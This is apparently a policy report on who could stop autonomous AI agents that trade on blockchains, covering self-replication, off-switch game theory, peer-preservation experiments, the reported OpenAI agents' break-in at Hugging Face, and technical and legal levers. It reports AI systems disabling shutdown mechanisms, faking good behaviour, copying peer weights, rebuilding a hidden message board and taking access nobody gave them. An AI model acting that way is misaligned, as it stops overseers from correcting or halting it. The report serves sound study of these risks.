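Some of an agent's arrangements may be in smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. Unless the author built in a way to change such a program, it runs as written, and even the author can't withdraw it. In 2016, an attacker drained tens of millions of dollars from The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's users could undo this only by changing the rules of the whole network. Some refused the change and kept the old version running.

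### Agents without an off switch

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for autonomous agents that "cannot be shut down". Such agents may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. The paper is a survey by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a group of academic and industry researchers. According to the survey, somebody may deploy such an agent on purpose, or an ordinary agent may escape the closed environment it runs in and copy itself elsewhere.

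Taken literally, the definition probably covers no agents, since cutting the power to enough machines would stop any program. Allen and colleagues more usefully ask how to shut down agents on infrastructure where "no single party has the authority or ability to intervene". An agent is unstoppable in this weaker sense if several parties have to find each other and agree in order to stop it.

Hu and Fangting add neglect as a third way that agents can become hard to switch off. An owner may die or lose the key that controls the agent, or an organisation that owns one may dissolve. None of this changes anything on the blockchain, so the agent keeps trading. Hu and Fangting speculate about a future in which many agents have lost their owners, though people already lose the keys to cryptocurrency wallets all the time.

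One legitimate reason to deploy an agent that its owner can't interfere with is that other people can then trust it. Suppose an agent runs an auction and collects secret bids. The bidders may worry that its owner will read the bids and tip off a friend. If the agent runs in sealed hardware, the processor can issue a certificate that shows which program is running, so the bidders no longer have to rely on the owner's word.

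This argument supports agents that nobody can tamper with, but such agents could still have a stop function. The auction program could include one that returns every bid, and bidders could see it in the code before they took part. They might still object, because an owner could use the function to cancel an auction that was going badly. The certificate also has limits, because it shows only which code runs. When that code includes a language model, nobody can tell from the code what the agent will do.

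An agent could also be hard to switch off because its owner wanted it to be. On a public website, Hu and Long let people draft a will for an AI agent that would act after their death and that no relative, court or platform could override. One participant wanted the agent to look after their social media photos forever and touch up the bad ones. The agents exist only in simulation, so the wills show what people might ask for but not whether anyone would pay for it.

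### Spore.fun and the new standards

The closest real case is Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024. Its agents run on language models in sealed hardware and hold their own wallets and social media accounts. They pay for their computing by issuing and selling digital tokens, and they create successor agents. According to Hu and Long, no human can intervene to stop them.

Hu and Fangting report that some lines of agents survived market pressure and others went extinct. They also report that the agents exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and that descendants came to behave differently from one another. Exposure to social media was enough to make their ideological views diverge. An agent that somebody wants to stop in five years may therefore have little in common with the one its owner launched. However, both accounts come from works of speculative design, and Hu is an author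 of both. The extinctions also suggest that these agents were much more fragile than the word "unstoppable" implies.

Two technical standards make it easier for agents to do business without an account, though both also serve other purposes. The first, x402, revives an error code, 402, that the designers of the web's basic protocol reserved for "Payment Required". Hardly anyone used the code, partly because people find it tiresome to decide whether a page is worth two cents, which isn't a problem for agents. With x402, a website can post a price and the agent can pay it in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. The agent can buy from a site it has never visited without registering.

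The second is ERC-8004, a standard for public registries on Ethereum. Agents can list their services there, and others can rate their work, so that strangers can find and judge one another. Allen and colleagues point out that putting a claim on a blockchain doesn't make it accurate. A listing also doesn't reveal who owns the agent, so ERC-8004 by itself supplies the licence plate that Chan and colleagues envisage but no register of owners.

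### What "unstoppable" leaves out

Sealed hardware stops the machine's owner from reading an agent's secret key, but the owner can still unplug the machine. If no copy of the key exists elsewhere, the agent then loses its money too. Allen and colleagues also caution that users have to trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the hardware's own secret key, and that attackers may find other ways in.

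An agent can make itself harder to shut down by running on several hosts, but the protection depends on how independent the hosts are, which their number alone doesn't show. Suppose an authority asks ten hosts to refuse an agent, and each complies with a probability of 90%. If they decide independently, all ten refuse only 35% of the time, so the agent keeps running in 65% of cases. If all ten rent their machines from the same data centre company, and that company also complies with a probability of 90%, the agent keeps running in at most 10% of cases.

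Allen and colleagues repeat the complaint that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", but they don't measure how true this is of computing power. Their examples show that decentralisation is often partial. On SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services, smart contracts handle the payments while each seller runs its model on its own servers. Most x402 payments use stablecoins, whose main issuers are companies that can freeze them and have done so. Some blockchains have also had several major outages, though Bitcoin has had none for well over a decade.

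Gong describes the same problem as a chain of delegation. An agent may rely on a model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, each of which relies on software or cloud machines that someone else controls. Switching suppliers doesn't help if they all depend on the same company, and the agent's owner may not know such a company exists.

Money can also keep an agent running. Hu and Fangting write that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but can't die, because anyone can revive it decades later by topping up its wallet. That holds for a smart contract, which stays on the ledger, but an agent that runs on rented machines also needs somebody to have paid to store its memory and keys. An agent can avoid running out of funds by spending no more than the yield on its endowment, as in Hu and Long's design. If it costs $1,000 a year to run and its savings earn 4%, $25,000 would keep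 it going indefinitely, unless prices rose or the investment failed.

### Can agents copy themselves?

An agent that could move to new machines by itself would be much harder to stop, because its hosts would have to cut it off faster than it could find new ones. Some of the evidence Allen and colleagues cite comes from Pan and colleagues, who showed that existing models could create a separate running copy of themselves on the same machine. In their first experiments, in 2024, one downloadable model did this in 50% of trials and another in 90%.

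It is harder for an agent to copy itself to outside machines. Black and colleagues found in 2025 that models could do many of the steps, such as renting cloud servers and writing programs that spread, but couldn't complete the whole process and struggled especially with identity checks. On this evidence, Allen and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that replication onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach".

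That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The best model that Black and colleagues tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now very old. Allen and colleagues themselves cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of tasks agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Even at that pace, agents would have been able to complete tasks about six times as long eighteen months after the test. Identity checks are also an obstacle only at hosts that carry them out.

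Events in 2026 also suggest that agents can work around not having accounts of their own. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories, and had used accounts that other agents had created on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses this case and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Both cases show that agents sometimes acquire access that nobody gave them, though neither involved an agent setting itself up permanently on outside machines.

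How hard it is to stop an agent's copies depends partly on what gets copied. If the agent rents its model, a copy consists of the harness, the memory and perhaps the keys, and may fit in a small file. Such copies can spread easily, but they all stop if the model's supplier recognises them and refuses service, unless they can switch to another model. An agent that carries its own model doesn't depend on a supplier in this way, but each copy needs a machine powerful enough to run the model, and somebody has to pay for that machine.

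### Agents that would each wait for permission

Besides the technical obstacles, a group of agents can be hard to stop because of how its members respond to one another, even if each would accept correction when working alone.

The theory starts with *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which models one agent and one person. Suppose a trading agent thinks a deal is equally likely to gain its principal 4 or lose 2. If it acts at once, the expected gain is 1. If it asks first, and the principal knows which kind of deal this is, the principal approves a good deal and blocks a bad one, so the expected gain is 2. The agent does better by asking because the principal knows what it is unsure about. But if the principal gives the wrong answer more than one time in three, the agent does better by acting without asking.

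Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study the case of two agents in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. They call an agent corrigible if waiting for approval is at least as good for it as acting or shutting itself off. In their example, two countries each have an AI system that has spotted a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act at once, wait for its government's approval, or switch itself off. The table gives one system's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

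| This system | Other system acts | Other system waits | Other system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits for approval | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the other system is off, a system gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so each is corrigible on its own. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither has a reason to change. But if one acts, the other gets 3 by acting too and only 2 by waiting. So both acting is also stable, even though each then gets 3 instead of 6. Two trading agents that hold the same falling share may face a similar choice, because the one that stops to ask permission sells later and probably for less.

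The result is narrower than the claim that corrigible agents form incorrigible groups. Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if an agent acts without approval in at least one stable outcome, even when a better stable outcome exists. With the payoffs in the table, a system that expects the other either to act or to wait should wait unless it thinks the chance of the other acting is above two thirds. If each system could reliably see that the other was waiting, that might be enough to stop both from acting without approval.

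The problem can arise even without rivalry. In the paper's main analysis, all the agents and the human receive the same payoff and differ only in what they believe about it. The outcome then depends on whether the combined value of the agents' actions is just the sum of their separate values. If it is, agents that would each wait when acting alone will also wait when acting as a group.

When the values of two agents' actions don't simply add up, even a small difference can make an agent act without waiting for a person's decision. Suppose an agent's uncertainty about the gain from its action follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let β measure how error-prone it thinks the person is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a lone agent waits only if the expected gain lies between −σ² ÷ 2β and σ² ÷ 2β. If σ and β are both 1, the upper limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects a gain of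 0.4 will wait. Now suppose the two agents' actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. Once the other agent acts, this agent's own action adds 0.55, which is over the limit, so it acts without waiting. In a market, the values of two trades rarely just add up, because each trade moves the price.

This part of the model has only two agents, and they choose at the same time, without communicating. Agrawal and colleagues don't know whether the problem gets worse or better in larger groups, or when agents learn about each other over time. Corrigibility here also means asking before acting, so an agent that sells without permission might still obey an order to stop.

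In the attack on Hugging Face, agents may have encouraged one another to keep going. Anderson reports that one OpenAI agent reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". OpenAI had once cleared the agents' hidden message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. If a company stops only some agents in a group, the rest may restore what it removed. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged bad behaviour without causing it. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests, so ordinary agents might not do the same.

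### Agents that keep each other running

Nobody can watch thousands of agents at once, so firms will probably use some agents to supervise others. That works only if the supervisors are willing to switch the others off. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models often weren't. The researchers told a model about its past interactions with another model, then gave it a task that conflicted with keeping the other one running. Without being told to protect the other model, some models disabled the shutdown process, pretended to be better behaved than they were, or copied the other model's weights to safety. They protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99%, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

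A peer's presence also made models more likely to resist their own shutdown. According to the researchers' summary in Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when a peer existed but rarely did so alone. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a test of four models with and without information about a peer. With that information, self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. Not every model reacted this way, and the results also included full compliance.

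Models can also resist shutdown when acting alone. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told not to. Small changes in wording had a large effect. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which developers use for standing instructions.

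A model may resist shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off, or because it misunderstands what people want. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* points to the second explanation. Gemini's recorded reasoning suggested that it recognised it was in a simulation, and it often considered whether the real puzzle was to get around the shutdown notice and still solve the maths problems. The paper still treats concern about shutdown resistance as legitimate, since instructions in real deployments are often unclear too.

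Rates are much lower in broader tests. *Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, put Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, often out of overeagerness. The high figures above come from situations that researchers built around a shutdown, so they are weak evidence of how often a supervising agent would refuse in practice. The comparisons with and without a peer are more informative, because the same model faced much the same decision both times.

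Agents don't always protect each other, as Anthropic's sabotage experiment showed. An AI supervisor might therefore be too lenient with an agent it has worked with and too eager to switch off one that gets in its way.

Whether an agent is willing to be switched off matters much less when it can't interfere with the switch. In the tests with high rates of resistance, models could interfere with the mechanism meant to stop them. A cloud company can shut down a rented machine without the cooperation of the agent running on it or any other agent.

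### Payments that have already gone

Even successfully stopping an agent doesn't bring back the money it has spent. If an agent pays $5 every second for data and its owner takes 20 minutes to notice that the data is worthless, the agent will have made 1,200 payments worth $6,000. If it paid by card, the bank might reverse some of them. Payments on a blockchain are final by design, so the owner has to ask each recipient for a refund, and many may be anonymous. A stablecoin issuer can sometimes freeze the tokens after they arrive, but that doesn't return them to the payer.

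A signed payment remains valid even if the agent that signed it no longer exists, so some payments may still go through after the agent is switched off. A smart contract may hold money that it will release when a seller delivers, and an order on an exchange may stay open until somebody accepts it. To cancel a payment that the network hasn't processed yet, the owner usually has to send a replacement signed with the same key. If that key existed only in sealed hardware that somebody has destroyed, nobody can sign the replacement or ever move the money left in the wallet.

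An orderly stop would therefore mean blocking new payments first, then cancelling whatever can be cancelled and moving the remaining money, and switching off the agent last. This takes longer than simply switching it off and requires access to the wallet, which the owner may not have if the agent runs in sealed hardware.

Spending limits work better because they apply before the money leaves. Allen and colleagues argue that a bad reputation comes too late to prevent harm, and they suggest spending caps written into the blockchain and circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends much faster than usual. With a cap of $500 an hour, the owner in the example would have lost at most $500 in those 20 minutes instead of $6,000. But someone has to build the cap into the wallet before the agent starts trading, and a person who wants an unstoppable agent has little reason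 to do so.

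## Which actors could stop such agents in practice?

Every agent needs something that somebody could cut off. But the actors who could do this fastest often don't know that anything is wrong, and others may know about the problem but be unable to act. The speeds in this table are rough and are measured from when an actor has identified the agent and decided to stop it.

| Actor | What it can cut | How fast | What escapes | Who else is hurt |
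|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The whole agent, if it kept control | Seconds | Copies elsewhere, signed payments | Its own customers |
| Model provider | Answers from its model | Seconds | Agents that switch models | Others on the same account |
| Cloud company or computing network | The machine | Minutes | Copies on other hosts | Other programs on the machine |
| Chip maker | The certificate for sealed hardware | Days | Programs already running | Others who use the same chip |
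| Blockchain validators | Some transactions, or the whole chain | Hours to weeks | Money on other chains | Every user, if the chain halts |
| Protocol administrators | One lending or trading program | Minutes to a week | Protocols that nobody can pause | Everyone with money in it |
| Stablecoin issuer | The tokens in a wallet | Minutes to days | Other kinds of token | Anyone who shares the wallet |
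| Exchange | The route into ordinary money | Minutes | Agents that never cash out | Customers it flags by mistake |
| Internet provider | A connection or a website | Hours | Other routes and copies | Unrelated sites at the same address |
| Counterparties | Their own dealings with the agent | Immediately | Anyone still willing to deal | Honest agents they can't identify |

### A company stopping its own agents

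Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to its technical report, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, a week after it ended. These agents should have been the easiest kind for OpenAI to stop, because they ran its own models on its own machines.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, since they were running on its own machines, but its staff didn't realise how serious the problem was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious network activity. They traced it to the test and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, they took offline an internal server that agents had taken over, and two days later the tests resumed. After a second alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the active runs. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down the whole family of models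 involved, but on 29 July, ten days after the second alert, they found another version still running and shut that down too.

OpenAI also paused much more than the agents at fault. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. Smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The attack was already over by the time of the two-week pause, but the pause gave OpenAI time to secure its machines.

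OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI revised its monitoring after the attack. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

The more important change may be a new rule for severe alerts. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, staff needed a reason to stop the agents. For the most severe problems, OpenAI eventually wants software to shut agents down without waiting for a person.

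### Model providers, hosts and chip makers

A company that sells access to its model usually knows less about a customer's agent than OpenAI knew about its own tests. Anderson describes a cyber-espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which hackers split the work among several Claude agents so that each piece looked harmless. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect that the pieces were parts of an attack. A pricing cartel may be even harder to detect, because a request to choose a price looks the same whether or not the seller is colluding, and the seller's rival may use another company's model.

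Once a provider has found the agent, it can refuse service within seconds. But a software company may run agents for a thousand shops through one account. Unless the provider can tell the agents apart, it can stop the bad one only by closing the account, which would also cut off the other 999.

Hosting companies can act just as bluntly. On 2 November 2022, the German host Hetzner, whose terms forbade cryptocurrency operations, blocked more than 1,000 machines that helped to run the Solana blockchain. They held about a fifth of the network's stake, the tokens that determine how much each machine's vote counts. The blockchain kept running on the other machines while the affected operators moved to new hosts, but an agent running only on a Hetzner server would have stopped.

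Sealed hardware makes it harder for a host to find the right agent. The host can see how much power and data a program uses but not what the program does, so it may have to match the times of the agent's blockchain payments with activity on its machines. If the host can't identify the agent this way, it can only switch off every sealed program it hosts.

The chip maker can revoke the certificate that allows sealed hardware to prove which program it runs. The chip keeps working, so a running agent can still sign payments. Revocation matters when somebody checks the certificate, such as a cautious trading partner or a service that returns the agent's secret key after a restart. The chip maker also has to know which chip the agent is using, because revoking the certificates of a whole product line would affect banks and hospitals that use the same hardware.

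More crudely, a host may be able to empty an agent's wallet. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets from the sealed parts of current Intel and AMD processors. It needs physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. A host could use such an attack to copy the agent's key and take its money, leaving any surviving copies of the agent without those funds. A dishonest host could steal from a harmless agent in the same way.

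### When validators step in

Validators are the computers that check a blockchain's transactions and add them to the ledger. No single validator can permanently block or reverse a payment, but validators have intervened together several times.

On 17 June 2016, an attacker began stealing ether, Ethereum's currency, from The DAO. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. Ethereum's users reversed the theft 33 days later, on 20 July, by adopting new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. This was possible only because The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks. If the attacker had been able to sell the ether immediately, a reversal would have taken it from whoever had bought it.

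On 6 October 2022, an attacker targeted BNB Chain, a blockchain associated with the exchange Binance. The attacker exploited a bridge, a program that moves assets between blockchains, to create 2 million BNB tokens worth about $570 million. The chain had only 26 active validators. Within hours, its developers asked them to stop, and they halted the whole chain until the next morning. Roughly $100 million had already reached other blockchains, but the halt trapped most of the tokens and also prevented everyone else from using the chain.

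Sui's validators froze a thief's money without halting the blockchain for everyone else. On 22 May 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, a trading protocol on Sui. The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum before the validators began to ignore transactions from the attacker's addresses, which trapped the other $162 million or so. A week later, a vote with about 91% of the stake in favour approved a software change that moved the trapped money out of the attacker's control without the attacker's signature. This showed that enough validators acting together can move money on Sui without the holder's secret key.

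How many validators have to cooperate depends on the design of the blockchain. On Sui, a transaction needs approval from validators with about two thirds of the stake, so a little over one third can block it by refusing. On Ethereum, one validator at a time proposes the next block of transactions, about every 12 seconds. If a share q of proposers leaves out an agent's payments and the others accept them, the average wait is

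12 seconds ÷ (1 − q).

When half the proposers refuse to include an agent's transactions, the agent waits 24 seconds on average. When 99% refuse, it waits an average of 20 minutes. A 20-minute delay would ruin a fast trading strategy but wouldn't stop the agent from paying its rent. To block the payments completely, a majority of validators would also have to reject other validators' blocks that contain them.

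These precedents show that several parties acting together can often stop what none of them could stop alone. But all of these cases involved large, obvious thefts, and many of the people who had to cooperate held tokens that would lose value if the thief succeeded. Validators would have much less reason to act against an agent that keeps the price of shoes 10% too high. They would also have to agree that the agent had done something wrong, which they couldn't determine from the blockchain's records.

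### Protocols that somebody can pause, and one that nobody can

Many financial protocols on blockchains have administrators who can pause them. Allen and colleagues note that protocols governed by votes often also have a security council, a small group that can overturn a vote by signing jointly if it suspects fraud. A pause may prevent an agent, along with everyone else, from withdrawing money lent through the protocol.

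This power may be too slow or may have expired. In September 2021, a faulty update to the lending protocol Compound began giving users far too many reward tokens. The developers had no emergency switch for these payments, and any change required a voting process that took about seven days. The trading protocol Balancer let its administrators pause its pools of money, but in many pools only for a limited period after launch. When an attacker stole about $128 million from Balancer and related protocols in November 2025, the administrators paused the pools they still could, but the period had run out for many older ones.

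Tornado Cash is the best-known protocol whose core nobody can pause. It consists of smart contracts on Ethereum that pool many people's deposits, so outsiders can't easily tell whose money comes out. In 2020, its developers gave up their power to change the main contracts. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions that barred Americans from using Tornado Cash. The Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

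Companies that dealt with Tornado Cash reacted quickly to the sanctions. GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts, the main website went offline, and Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze about $75,000 in the sanctioned addresses. By November 2022, nearly four fifths of new Ethereum blocks came through services that left out transactions with those addresses. By the formula above, a user still waited only about a minute on average for such a transaction to be included. Deposits fell steeply, but the contracts kept working for anyone who had a copy of the website or knew how to use them directly.

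In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning contracts that nobody can own, control or change. The law allowed the Treasury to block property, and the court held that these contracts aren't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Legal action was more effective against the developers than against the contracts. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Allen and colleagues explain that the legal argument against the developers depends on their maintaining the service, not on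 their having written contracts that nobody can change.

Nobody stopped the Tornado Cash contracts, but authorities and companies made them much harder to use and punished people who had built the service. An AI agent is easier to stop in one respect, because it needs a machine that somebody keeps paying for. But prosecutors may have a harder time if the agent's developer left long ago and nobody maintains it.

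### Freezing money and closing exits

A stablecoin issuer can freeze its coins in one wallet without affecting the rest of the blockchain, something validators rarely do. In November 2023, Tether, the largest issuer, announced that it had frozen about $225 million in wallets linked to a human-trafficking and fraud network in Southeast Asia. It acted after investigating for several months with the US Justice Department.

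Technically, a freeze takes one transaction, but deciding to make it can take much longer. Tether also requires several people to sign, and the first signature is visible on the blockchain before the freeze takes effect. The compliance firm AMLBot reported in 2025 that owners had moved about $78 million out of wallets during these gaps since 2017, and that one gap lasted 44 minutes. An agent can watch the blockchain all the time, so it is less likely than a person to miss such a gap.

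An agent can also exchange its stablecoins for ether, which has no issuer, or for DAI, a more decentralised dollar token. The exchange takes one transaction, so a freeze works best without warning. Issuers don't always want to freeze tokens. Circle froze those in Tornado Cash's addresses soon after the sanctions, while Tether announced that it would wait for a request from law enforcement. If an issuer freezes the address of a pool where thousands of people trade, all of them lose access to their tokens.

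Exchanges where people turn tokens into bank money check their customers' identities and can block a deposit within minutes. Allen and colleagues note that financial regulation has mostly applied at these exchanges, because ordinary users of cryptocurrency don't count as money transmitters under US guidance from 2013. An agent that earns tokens and spends them on computing never has to use such an exchange.

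Even a thief who wants to cash out can avoid exchanges for a long time. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The FBI published many of the addresses involved within a week, and Bybit offered rewards for help with freezing the money. A month after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still trace almost 89% of the funds, but that only about 3.5% had been frozen.

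### Blocking the connection

Internet providers can cut off a house or block an address, but an agent in a data centre shares its connection with many other programs. It may also send its traffic through a server elsewhere. Blocking addresses can also be imprecise. Since early 2025, Spanish internet providers under court orders against illegal football broadcasts have blocked addresses belonging to the network company Cloudflare during matches, which also makes many unrelated websites that share those addresses unreachable.

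An agent's counterparties can be more precise, since each only has to refuse its own dealings with the agent. A shop can block an agent that keeps cancelling orders, and it doesn't need a court or a host to help. But the shop has to recognise the agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon says it blocked Comet in August and that Perplexity got around the block within a day by updating the software. Perplexity argues that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

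Counterparties can stop an agent completely only if nearly all of them refuse to deal with it. If 95% of the sellers of computing power refuse, the agent can still rent from the rest, who have a reason to welcome it because it has few alternatives and may pay more.

### Limits that act by themselves

Automatic limits avoid most of these delays because nobody has to notice a problem first. Besides the spending caps and circuit breakers described earlier, Allen and colleagues suggest limiting the number of transactions.

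Caps and breakers cover each other's weaknesses. For example, an agent might normally spend $100 an hour and have a breaker in its wallet that suspends it when spending reaches $500 within any hour. If a fault makes it spend $1,000 a minute, the breaker stops it after half a minute and $500. But an agent that spends $490 every hour never triggers the breaker and loses $11,760 a day. A cap of $3,000 a day would stop it after about six hours, but would probably be too slow on its own.

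The limit also has to cover everything the agent controls. If each wallet may spend $500 an hour and the agent can open 20 funded wallets, its real limit is $10,000 an hour. A colluding agent would rarely reach either kind of limit, because it can overcharge thousands of customers while spending almost nothing.

Circuit breakers also suspend agents by mistake. If they wrongly suspend each agent once every 1,000 hours, a market with 10,000 agents has about ten false alarms an hour. That may be acceptable for shopping agents. But in a financial crash, many agents trade unusually at the same time, so breakers could remove thousands of buyers at once. Trading firms had a similar effect in May 2010 when they switched off their own systems.

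Limits are easier to enforce if the agent never holds an unrestricted key. A website can revoke an ordinary software permission, but not a private key, which *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* compares to a bearer asset. Newer wallets are smart contracts and can let an agent make payments without owning the main key. An owner could give an agent a limited key that expires every night unless the owner renews it. If the owner died or lost interest, the agent could not spend from the next day on.

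Trading partners might insist that an agent use a wallet with built-in limits, even if its owner wouldn't choose one. The rules of a smart-contract wallet are usually public, so a partner can check them before dealing with the agent. A lender, for instance, might accept only agents whose wallets have a daily cap and a named person who can suspend them.

Agent IDs would make such checks more useful. The licence plate that Chan and colleagues envisage would be part of an ID that also links a running agent to certificates about it, such as one stating which tools it may use. If the certifier finds a problem, it can revoke the certificate, and counterparties can then refuse to deal with the agent, much as web browsers warn people about insecure sites. A trusted intermediary might hold the name of the person responsible and disclose it only to authorised parties, for example in a lawsuit.

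Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents and people. A shop could then suspend agents' orders during an emergency and keep serving people. This works only if agents use the right channel, and Amazon accuses Comet of failing to do so.

Agent IDs are of little use until many counterparties ask for them. Chan and colleagues note that tools for supervising an agent or undoing its mistakes help even if few others adopt them, so a firm with limited resources might start there. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* calls for standard IDs and for automated containment that can respond as fast as AI systems act. The two should work well together, because containment software needs a reliable way to distinguish the agent it is containing from other agents.

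### One agent with $300,000

An invented case helps show how all these actors would fare together. An agent trades on Ethereum with $300,000 in USDC. It runs in sealed hardware on a machine it rents with cryptocurrency, and nobody else has a copy of its key. It uses a commercial model but can switch to a downloadable one. A fraudster tricks it into buying a worthless token, and it keeps buying at $1,000 a minute, which will use up all its money in five hours.

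If an agent must be stopped within a minute, only a limit built into its wallet beforehand is likely to work in time. The model provider and the host could each cut off their service, but neither would have reason to suspect a problem that soon. A cutoff by the provider would also achieve little, because the agent can switch to another model.

The person who deployed the agent may be able to stop it within a day. Suppose they notice after three hours, when it has lost $180,000, and persuade the host to switch off the machine. The purchases then stop, unless the agent has another copy of itself and its key on a second host, in which case that copy can keep buying. If the host also erases the machine and no copy of the key exists, nobody can ever use the remaining $120,000. Circle could freeze the wallet and stop every copy from spending the USDC, but it would probably want a legal order first,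 and the money would be gone by the time it had one.

With a cap of $5,000 an hour, the agent would have lost $15,000 after three hours instead of $180,000. Even if Circle took a full day to act, $180,000 would still be in the wallet. More money would be left when the other actors stepped in, though they would act no faster. If the agent held ether instead, no issuer could freeze its money, and the deployer would have to find every host.

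Within a month, investigators could trace the fraudster's tokens and ask exchanges to block them, though the Bybit case suggests that they might recover little. Ethereum's validators would almost certainly not reverse the trades to recover $300,000. The agent itself may also stop in that time. If it pays its host monthly and its wallet is empty or frozen, it can't pay the next bill, and the host will rent the machine to somebody else.

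## Who has the legal power to order a stop, and who should have it?

A hosting company can switch off an agent's machine within minutes, but it may not have the right to. If the agent turns out to be harmless, the company has probably broken its contract with a customer. A judge may have the right to order a stop but not know which machine the agent runs on.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) divides the problem into four questions about what people can technically interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies interrupting it, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator with a red stop button, because anyone can see the danger and anyone may press the button. Yet in February 2026, a man lay trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority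 then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

An AI agent's developer, the business that uses the agent and the host can each stop only part of the system. In most countries, no law puts anyone in charge of stopping all of it.

### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez, a law professor, studied how often anyone stops an AI system that causes harm. He took 1,480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms since 2003, and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. He dropped the cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

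The models recorded whether a technical cutoff, a company, a platform or cloud provider, a court or a government agency had stopped the system. In about 80% of cases, nothing had. The models also judged whether the system could feasibly have been stopped and, if the means didn't exist, whether technology or legal authority was missing.

Legal authority to intervene was missing more often than the technical means, but this varied by the kind of case. In cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased risk scores, somebody could usually have stepped in, but nobody had clear authority to. The technical means were mostly missing in cases involving physical harm or agentic systems. A price-fixing agent is an agentic system that causes economic harm, so these results don't settle which is more likely to be missing in its case. Agentic incidents were also rare in the database, and Perez's definition includes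 self-driving cars and patrolling robots, which may explain much of the result for agentic systems.

The finding about what was missing is also the least reliable. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on feasibility in only 60%. Some of that agreement is luck. Perez reports a standard correction for luck, Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance).

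The models' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.46 on what stopped the system and 0.32 on feasibility, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% and 41% of cases, respectively. On feasibility, the models therefore closed only about a third of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he fixed before applying them to the full set, but after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 cases.

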